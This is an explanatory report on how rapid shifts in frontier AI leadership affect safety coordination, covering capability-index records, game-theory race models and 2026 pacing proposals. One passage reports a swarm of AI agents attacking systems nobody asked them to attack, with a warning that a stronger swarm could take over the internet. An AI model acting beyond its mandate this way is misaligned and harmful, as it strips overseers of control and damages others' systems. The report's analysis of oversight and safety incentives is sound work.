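# How Rapid Changes in Frontier AI Market Leadership Affect Safety Coordination

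## What does it mean to lead in frontier AI, and how often does the leader change?

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies build them. Since early 2024 the lead has passed back and forth between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with xAI and Meta in the United States and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China some months behind. The order matters for safety because testing takes time. A company that expects a rival to overtake it next month has a reason to race, meaning to develop or release faster than it would if rivals were not doing the same. The opposite is pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of capability development so that safety work can keep up.

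A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the frontier. It has the capability lead when its best model is more capable than any other developer's, and that lead can be measured in points on an index of tests or in months. The market lead belongs to the company with the most revenue or users, which may well be a different company. A follower's lag is the number of months it needs to match a capability the leader has already shown. An entrant is a developer, from any country, that has newly come within reach of the frontier. "Within reach" has no agreed cut-off, so people can reasonably disagree about which developers count as entrants.

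### Forms of safety coordination

Safety coordination is any arrangement in which developers or states make their safety conduct depend on a shared norm, promise, rule or treaty. The loosest form is a habit of disclosure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safeguards, carries the same date. The *System Card* explains, for instance, that Fable and Mythos are one model in two configurations, and that Fable has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise has a section on safety and alignment. A company that stops disclosing loses little beyond some reputation, unless a law now requires the disclosure.

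A company's safety framework is a published document in which the company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. The company writes the framework itself and can change it without anyone else's agreement. Some frameworks contain conditional commitments, which are safety promises whose terms depend on what rivals do or how far ahead the company is. A change of leader is directly relevant to these commitments.

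Joint pacing is stricter still, because two or more developers agree to slow down together. Each gives up an advantage that the other could take, so each needs a way to check on the other, and the agreement achieves little if a developer close to the frontier doesn't join. A binding law makes compliance mandatory by setting a common rule for every developer at once, but only within the lawmaker's jurisdiction and often only above a size threshold. Agreements between states can apply across borders. They come last in the order because they could impose the strictest requirements, though a vague treaty with no inspections may bind a developer less than an ordinary statute does.

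### The record of leaders

Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can no longer rank them, so no single test can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses the scores to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty together. Models scored on both old and new tests make it possible to place easy and hard tests on the same scale. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point represents roughly 26 days of progress at the frontier.

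Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023 (summarised in *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest run, at a little over three months by Epoch's count. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. GPT-4 is a poor baseline because, as The Decoder points out, it was an outlier at launch. Its long lead partly reflects how far ahead it started, not just weak competition.

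Those 17 changes are between models, so they overstate how often one company displaces another. A newer Epoch AI table, with data as of 1 September 2026, gives the maker and release date of each record-setting model. It lists reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) separately from the rest. Merging the two lists, and leaving out models that a reasoning model had already beaten, again gives 17 record-setters after GPT-4. Eight were OpenAI models that beat another OpenAI model, and the other nine took the lead from a different company. A tenth change of company came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI (September 2026) scored it at 167 in *GPT-6 Astra*, against 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These counts, and the lengths of stay below, are calculated from Epoch's dates and scores.

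| Company in the lead | Model that took the lead | Release date | Days until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
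| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |

Counted this way, leadership looks much steadier than the seven-week figure suggests. Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI led on about 80 per cent of days, Anthropic on 15 per cent and Google on 5 per cent. OpenAI's three longest stays in the lead lasted six or seven months each. Google's two stays totalled 39 days.

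The environmental organisation Globaia, also working from Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between labs and puts the frontier at 174. Its figures may include releases from the autumn. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. But Globaia also puts GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's September table gives the March 2023 version 126, so the two counts may be based on different scores. Ten to twelve changes is a fair estimate from the available data.

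Some of these changes are also too small to be sure of. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro on the index by 161 to 160, giving Anthropic its first lead there since 2024. The table accompanying Epoch AI's July finding puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. By September Fable 5 led again, 162.5 to 161.7. The order changed although neither model had become better or worse, because Epoch re-estimates every score when it adds tests. Its 90 per cent ranges for the two models overlap almost entirely, at 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The median record-setter beat the previous record by about two points, which is less than the margin on either side of a typical recent score. If a company changes its conduct after losing such a lead, it is probably reacting to a rival's launch and the press around it, since the scores alone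 are weak evidence that it has fallen behind.

The index also mostly covers models that the public can use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and Epoch AI notes that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were already using the model before any public release. Epoch's September table has no score for it. OpenAI led throughout that spring on the public record, but that record doesn't show which developer had the most capable model internally. Internal capability may matter more for safety, since a developer can discover that a model has a dangerous capability well before selling access to it.

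### How far behind the followers are

Every record-setter since 2023 has come from an American company. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. That estimate uses scores only up to December 2025, but the September 2026 table allows a rough update. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released in August, was about five months behind. Both lags are near the short end of Epoch's range.

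They can't simply be added to Epoch's series, however, because the same arithmetic puts DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, only five weeks behind o1, far below Epoch's stated minimum. Epoch must have used earlier scores or measured the gap differently. A follower can also shorten its lag at lower cost through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. How far Chinese developers depend on American models in this way is disputed.

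Below OpenAI and Anthropic, nationality is a poor guide to rank. In Epoch AI's table, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored higher than the best models from xAI (156.2) and Meta (155.2). It also scored slightly higher than Google's best (157.1), though that difference is well within the margin of error. China's lag behind the United States in the summer of 2026 was therefore specifically a lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

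Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the models and nobody can recall them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, and by 8 points on the index. But 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, and Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. Release dates in the September table put the lag at almost six months for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and five for its Kimi K2.6. Four months is therefore probably a low estimate, and four to six would be safer.

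The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag overlap because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but they are different quantities. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max only as a paid service, while the American company OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

### Revenue follows its own course

The market lead has not tracked the index. OpenAI held the capability lead throughout the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic had not led the index since September 2024. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue and usage grew about 80-fold on an annualised basis that quarter, when it had planned for 10-fold growth (*It surprised us*, Clubic, May 2026).

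Comparing the two companies in dollars is harder, since both are private and most of the figures come from leaks. They are usually run rates, which multiply a recent month or quarter up to a full year. OpenAI's figure for 2025 has a named source: its finance chief put annualised revenue at over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News (2026) in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The figures for 2026 are weaker:

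- Anthropic was above $65 billion at the end of July, on the word of one unnamed source to Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.
- OpenAI was above $40 billion in mid-August, as The Business Times (August 2026) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*.
- OpenAI was near $70 billion by late September, according to unnamed sources in Axios (September 2026), *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*.

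The company concerned has confirmed neither the Reuters figure nor the Axios figure. A rise from just over $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks is hard to believe unless the reports measured different things or the August figure was already out of date. Taken at face value, the summer reports indicate that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue by August, but it is unclear who led in the autumn.

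A company can also lead in capability while being unable to sell its leading model. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after their launch. Fable 5 kept its place on the index during the suspension because the index scores models whether or not customers can use them.

### A new leader, a smaller gap, a new firm

People who worry about competition and safety tend to use "the race" for at least three different events, as if they were one. There is no reason to expect these events to have the same effect.

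In November 2025 Google took the lead from OpenAI, and 23 days later OpenAI took it back. Both were established firms that had published safety frameworks and answered to the same governments, so a change of leader between them could affect safety only through the change in rank. The company that has just lost the lead may cut testing to regain it, or a commitment that holds only while a company is ahead may lapse. The effect may also be very small, because a company that has lost the lead before and recovered it within weeks has less reason to panic the next time.

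The gap between the leader and its nearest follower can shrink without any change in rank. If the follower's lag falls from seven months to four, the leader has three fewer months to test a model before another company offers the same capability. The pressure comes from having less time, so a change of leader does not relieve it.

A new firm adds another party to coordinate with. It may have made none of the established companies' promises, and it may answer to a different government. If it publishes its weights, a later agreement cannot undo the release. Thinking Machines, which first appears in Epoch's table in July 2026, is an American company subject to the same national law as OpenAI, and its better model is about nine months behind the frontier. Moonshot is closer to the frontier and is not subject to that law.

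A new competitor can unsettle other companies without ever leading. OpenAI ranked first on the index both before and after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. The number of serious competitors and their distance from the leader both changed at once that month, so it is difficult to say which change any company was responding to.

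## How do the size of a lead and the number of rivals affect spending on safety?

A developer that wants to be first has to divide its time, money and computing power between making its model safe and finishing sooner. Economists and political scientists model this choice as a game between rivals, in which they can separately vary the size of the lead, the number of competitors, and what the competitors know about each other. Their results are arguments about what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions, and several reverse when an assumption changes.

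### A race with a fixed gap

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner finishes its AI, so the probability of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

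A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model excludes values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

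Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second best. The leader would like to take full precautions, but each precaution lowers its score and makes it easier to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore stays behind if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at that level. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes full precautions.

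The model doesn't measure leads in time, but they can be converted to months. Suppose full precautions would take any team ten months, so that each month of lead is a gap of 0.1, and set enmity at 0.5. A leader four months ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent risk of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its safety to 0.4, but its expected payoff would then be 0.4, the same as from staying behind (half of 0.8), so it gains nothing by trying. If the lead is only one month, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. A lead of five months or more would allow full precautions.

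Since only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this property to study a proposal in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise leaves less for rivals to fight over, so it works like a reduction in enmity. If each firm pledged half of the prize to causes that its rivals valued as highly as winning, effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader with a one-month lead would then raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4.

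These numbers are difficult to apply to real companies because doing so requires expressing the lead as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause, and nobody knows how long that delay would be. A lead of two points on a capability index could be large if good safeguards take a week to build and negligible if they take a year. The basic claim is still plausible: a company is more likely to finish its tests if it can do so without losing its place.

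### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, which lowers the risk in every version of the model. They compared teams that know no one's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 1 and μ set to 2.

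| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows no team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it is in a close race. Cutting its precautions slightly has a small chance of deciding the winner, but adds danger every time the team wins. With two teams and these numbers, the cut isn't worth making. When capabilities are public, the leader knows how close its nearest rival is, and it cuts precautions most when the rival is right behind. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. But a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, and as μ rises that becomes rarer than a close finish between the top two.

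However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. For two teams with both values at 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50 per cent, when no team knows any team's capability, even its own.

Extra teams increase the risk in most versions of the model because they make a close race more likely. With two teams, the average gap between first and second is a third of the capability range, and with five teams it is a sixth. The exception is when information is private and μ is high, because a larger field then makes a weak, risk-taking team less likely to win. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

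In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) attribute the harm from public information in the earlier model to its extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Under that assumption, a team can win the whole prize by cutting safety slightly. They argue that real races also depend on luck, since nobody knows which technical approach will work or when. Their two-player model has a setting called decisiveness, which controls how much a small performance advantage raises the chance of winning.

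In this model, public information may show two rivals that they are far apart, which leads them to compete less, or that they are close, which leads them to cut corners. The second effect is larger in a highly decisive race, and the result of Armstrong and colleagues holds. In a moderately decisive race, most players gain little from cutting corners, so they spend more on safety unless they know that they are nearly level. Players who don't know their rival's position keep taking risks because they might be in a close race, so public information is often safer than private information in moderately decisive races.

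The effect of published rankings therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth. The leader has changed often since 2024, which suggests that a small lead hasn't been decisive so far. People who expect AI to speed up its own development may still think the next small lead could last. Developers' beliefs matter more than the record, because they choose their precautions based on what they think they could lose. Published rankings also leave out unreleased models, so developers have only partial knowledge of their rivals.

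Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI better, because companies behind the leader also deploy powerful models. Over the plausible range, the risk of disaster rises as more of it depends on the loser. Losers tend to be weaker competitors that took fewer precautions to keep up. Each player can also rely on the other's safety work instead of paying for its own.

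### A follower that can catch up

A large gap may be dangerous too, if followers respond to desperation as well as opportunity. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, models two states racing to use a powerful technology. Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the follower can catch up or overtake. In every period, a state can wait and learn more or deploy the technology now. If it deploys, it chooses between a version it understands well and a stronger one that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

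The follower's behaviour depends on its enmity and on how far behind it is. A state that is very far behind waits, because even a reckless deployment would give it little chance of winning. A state with low enmity also waits, because it doesn't much mind losing. In both cases the risk is lower while the follower is behind and rises if it catches up. A follower with high enmity that is fairly close behind is willing to cut corners on safety, because it can't win otherwise. If it catches up, it no longer needs to take that gamble, and the shared risk falls.

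This contradicts the simpler model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a narrower gap never makes the leader safer. The results differ because the follower in Armstrong's model can cause a disaster only if it wins. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a risky follower can also make the leader more reckless, because the leader may deploy early to stop the follower from deploying something worse.

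Their result suggests that a narrowing gap could affect some pairs of rivals differently from others. Two American companies that lose customers to each other every few months may have fairly low enmity, so a close race between them could be more dangerous than a clear lead. The United States and China may mind each other's victory much more. If so, the most dangerous position for China could be a few months behind, and catching up could reduce the danger. But the model doesn't specify how many months count as fairly close, and enmity between governments is very hard to measure.

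Safety research can also backfire in this model. If researchers make a powerful version of the technology somewhat safer, a state that would have chosen a weaker version may now choose the powerful one. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. The effect matters most when enmity is low, because a cautious state deploys the riskier version only after a large safety improvement, and deploying it can cancel out that improvement. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always lower the total risk. When enmity is high, states would take the risk anyway, so safety research starts to help sooner.

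### More firms

Two-player models can't show what happens when another company joins the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety delays its AGI but lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe.

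Their main result is that fragmentation, in which a fixed total of resources is spread over more firms, moves resources from safety to speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the chance of catastrophe once it arrives is higher. A company with no rivals still wants AGI soon, but it doesn't have to beat anyone to it. Each added rival makes a firm more likely to lose the race, so every firm spends a larger share of its budget on speed. None of them gains much, because the others do the same.

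Fragmentation differs slightly from the entry of a new company with new money. If OpenAI split in two, the industry's total money and computing power would stay the same. An entrant such as Moonshot adds investors, engineers and chips, so it changes both the number of firms and the total resources. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, describes the result as applying to entry, with each firm devoting a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms join. The effect of the extra resources is a separate question in the model.

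The paper also identifies a critical number of firms above which the race is so unsafe that even the winner can expect to be worse off than if nobody had achieved AGI. The firms keep racing anyway. Asked why, Dziuda told UChicago Harris, "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part.

A firm can rationally stay in a race that it would prefer nobody ran. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner, everyone loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent whoever wins. Even the winner expects 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100 = −3.2, so a firm that could decide for the whole industry would stop the race. But a firm that drops out while the others continue expects −12, so it is better off competing for the prize.

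*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when firms deploy, and finds that fear of a catastrophe can't by itself stop the race. A rival's deployment would expose everyone to the catastrophe anyway, so the expected harm is the same whether a player races or drops out. In the example above, winning is better than dropping out by 8.8 whether the harm from the catastrophe is set at 100 or 1,000. This result depends on the assumption that one firm's restraint leaves the total danger unchanged, and it doesn't hold in every model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which high risk rules out perpetual racing.

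In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer on arrival if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous if it is above. A likely reason is that a firm with a prize worth winning will spend some of the extra resources on protecting it, while a firm that races only because others do will spend them on getting ahead. Limits on computing power therefore have the opposite effects in the model. They always delay AGI, but they make it safer when there are many firms and less safe when there are few.

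The policy results follow from this. Besides limits on resources, the authors consider consolidation, binding commitments and a cautious public project, and they find that each can improve welfare in some conditions:

- Consolidation reduces the number of firms and therefore the share of resources that goes to speed. Dziuda suggested combining it with support for the remaining firms, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities.
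- A firm that can credibly commit to slower, safer development may gain from doing so, because its rivals then have less need to hurry. All of them can end up better off.
- A government project that puts safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris points to Switzerland as a country that is working on something similar.

Bueno de Mesquita added that a firm may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since a rule that also binds its rivals lets it spend more on safety without falling behind. This would explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. But executives could also do this because they believe their rivals are careless and think that staying in the race makes the race safer.

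A merger between the second and third companies reduces the number of rivals, but it may also create a stronger follower. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that would shrink the lead and make the leading company less careful, even though they recommend encouraging teams to merge. An American regulator also cannot merge Chinese developers, so it might end up with fewer American companies and the same number of rivals abroad.

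*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. It finds that the danger is greatest with two rivals and that adding more makes every firm less reckless. Firms in this model choose how loosely to restrict their technology, rather than how to divide a budget. Looser limits make a firm's technology stronger in the contest, but the firm with the loosest limits determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. When there are many rivals, a small loosening is less likely to change who wins, so firms are less tempted to loosen their limits.

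Polborn's result holds only if firms care enough about catastrophe. In the model, the temptation to loosen the limits is proportional to π(N − 1) / (N(N + π)), where N is the number of rivals and π is the ratio of the value of winning to the loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, going from two rivals to five cuts the temptation by about a third. If winning is worth ten times as much, the same change increases it by more than a quarter. Two rivals are the worst case only when π is below 1 (at exactly 1, two and three are equally bad). Assuming that π is below 1 is reasonable for people who take extinction seriously, but less obviously so for a firm that thinks of a catastrophe as a lawsuit or a bankruptcy.

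In both of these models, a single developer is safer than two competitors. The models differ on the effect of adding a third, fourth or fifth because they make different assumptions about what a firm gives up to go faster. The 2026 result seems closer to reality if firms take money and staff away from safety research, while the earlier result may be closer if they release AI models with weaker restrictions. Real developers can do both, so the effect of an additional firm on total risk is uncertain even in theory.

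The earlier model also suggests that how much an entrant wants to win may matter more than the number of rivals. In every equilibrium where each firm settles on one definite choice, all firms have equally strict limits. How strict those limits can be depends entirely on the firm that values winning most. An entrant that badly wants to win can therefore loosen everyone's limits, while a cautious entrant does little to restrain the others. The model also always has a bad equilibrium in which all firms drop their limits, because no single firm can reduce the danger by keeping its own.

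### Waiting for rivals, and customers who leave

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when competing firms deploy an AI system whose safety is uncertain. If the first firm to deploy gains a lasting advantage, competition leads to premature deployment. But a firm can also learn from a rival's early deployment whether the technology is safe, without running the risk itself. Competition can therefore slow deployment, because some firms wait and too few enter.

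The paper finds that premature deployment becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. This is a little surprising, since a firm should learn more from a rival's experience when their systems are similar. It also gives less reason to expect AI companies to wait. Frontier developers use similar methods, and distillation can make their models even more alike, so the models probably share many weaknesses.

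Waiting for a rival to deploy first can't protect anyone from that first deployment. A follower can learn from a rival's minor failures, such as buggy code, with little harm to the world, but if the first sign of trouble is a large-scale disaster, the lesson comes too late. A company that has just lost the lead may also feel less able to wait than one that never expected to lead.

The more familiar argument for competition is that customers punish carelessness. A company whose coding agent deletes a client's files is likely to lose that client, especially if another company sells a model that is nearly as good. On this view, a small lead improves safety because customers can easily switch, while a leader with no close rival can make more mistakes before customers leave.

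*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) partly supports this argument. Drawing on the economics of accidents, Trout finds that market forces strengthen the incentives from legal liability when the risks are small or when accidents involve the product's own buyers. But market forces do too little to discipline companies over catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout's recommendation of compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks suits Trout's employer, an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research.

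Customer pressure may not extend to rare catastrophes, because customers can only punish what they can observe. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The more dangerous company still has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. If neither company has a catastrophe, their records will look the same. But customers can immediately see which company has the better model or the earlier release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

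Most of the victims of a catastrophe might never have bought anything from the company responsible, so they couldn't take their business elsewhere, and in the worst case no customers would survive to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that private companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Liability can provide some of the missing incentive, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Trout adds that an AI accident comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. The careless company would bear only part of that damage, and careful companies would suffer too.

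Customer pressure probably leads competing companies to work on reliability, privacy and everyday errors. But it could draw money away from preventing catastrophic risks if a company has a fixed safety budget and customers notice only the everyday failures.

### What the models predict when the ranking changes

The table gives each model's prediction for a new leader, a smaller gap and an entrant.

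| Model | New leader, same gap | Smaller gap | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, everyone's capability known | No effect | Leader takes fewer precautions once the gap is smaller than the enmity | No effect unless it reaches the top two |
| Emery and colleagues, capabilities public | No effect | More corner-cutting when the two are close | Only two players |
| Stafford and colleagues | No separate result | More risk if enmity is moderate or the follower is weak; less if enmity is high and the follower is capable | Only two players |
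| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No result on rank | No result on rank | Larger share of resources goes to speed |
| Polborn | No firm is ahead | No firm is ahead | Less recklessness if catastrophe outweighs the prize, unless the entrant wants to win more than anyone else |
| Choi and colleagues | No result on rank | No result on rank | May deploy too early, or wait and learn |

The entry for Armstrong and colleagues is consistent with their finding that extra teams increase risk, because that finding is an average over races in which the capabilities are still unknown. In the version of the model where everyone can see the ranking, the leader's safety depends only on the team in second place, so a company that enters in fifth place and stays there does not affect it.

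A change of leader has no effect in the first two rows because those models are static. Each competitor starts with a fixed capability and chooses its precautions once, so none can overtake another. Polborn's model is also static, apart from an extension in which the players move in turn. A static model could only treat Google's brief lead in late 2025 and OpenAI's return to first place as two separate races. If the gap were the same in both, the model would give the leader the same level of safety each time.

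This leaves out what the companies expected to happen next. A leader that expects to be overtaken within weeks whatever it does has little reason to cut testing to protect its lead. A company that thinks the next release will settle the race has a much stronger reason to cut testing, even if the gap is the same. Stafford and colleagues allow the follower to overtake, but their model has only two competitors. The frontier AI industry has at least three competitors and frequent overtaking, and none of the results here cover that combination.

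## Can rivals agree to slow down while their ranking is changing?

In most of the models above, each company chooses its precautions only once, so an agreement is impossible because nobody can respond to what a rival has done. Real developers watch each other for years. A company that slows down can see whether its rivals do the same, and can speed up again if they don't. In 2026 the heads of several American developers said publicly that they favoured pacing, and two economists worked out when pacing would be in such companies' own interest.

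### What the companies promised in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) summarises it as a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The statement did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023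 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his proposal companies would go on training models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm it. He set out three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
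- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. In effect, he declined the central request. A company that withholds a finished model can still use it to build the next one, which was the first of Amodei's two worries. Fudenberg and Koh also count Demis Hassabis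 of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out.

By mid-October Anthropic had given access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction but can't reveal what was removed. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty, have more limited arrangements.

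At about that time, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* described OpenAI's version as still a promise. In December, the newsletter writer thezvi praised both companies for the commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but complained that the access fell short of an employee's because the companies had intellectual property to protect. Reuters had already reported that both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which makes the results harder to trust. Close competition probably makes these disputes worse, since a leaked method is most useful to a rival only a few months behind.

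The other two steps had produced less. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a White House accord on independent evaluations, but evaluations check a company's conduct without limiting its speed. Amodei had warned that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. Still, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he urged companies to set standards together without waiting for legislation. The United States had also moved towards an incident hotline with China.

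On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Authorities could also block training or deployment if capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the proposals.

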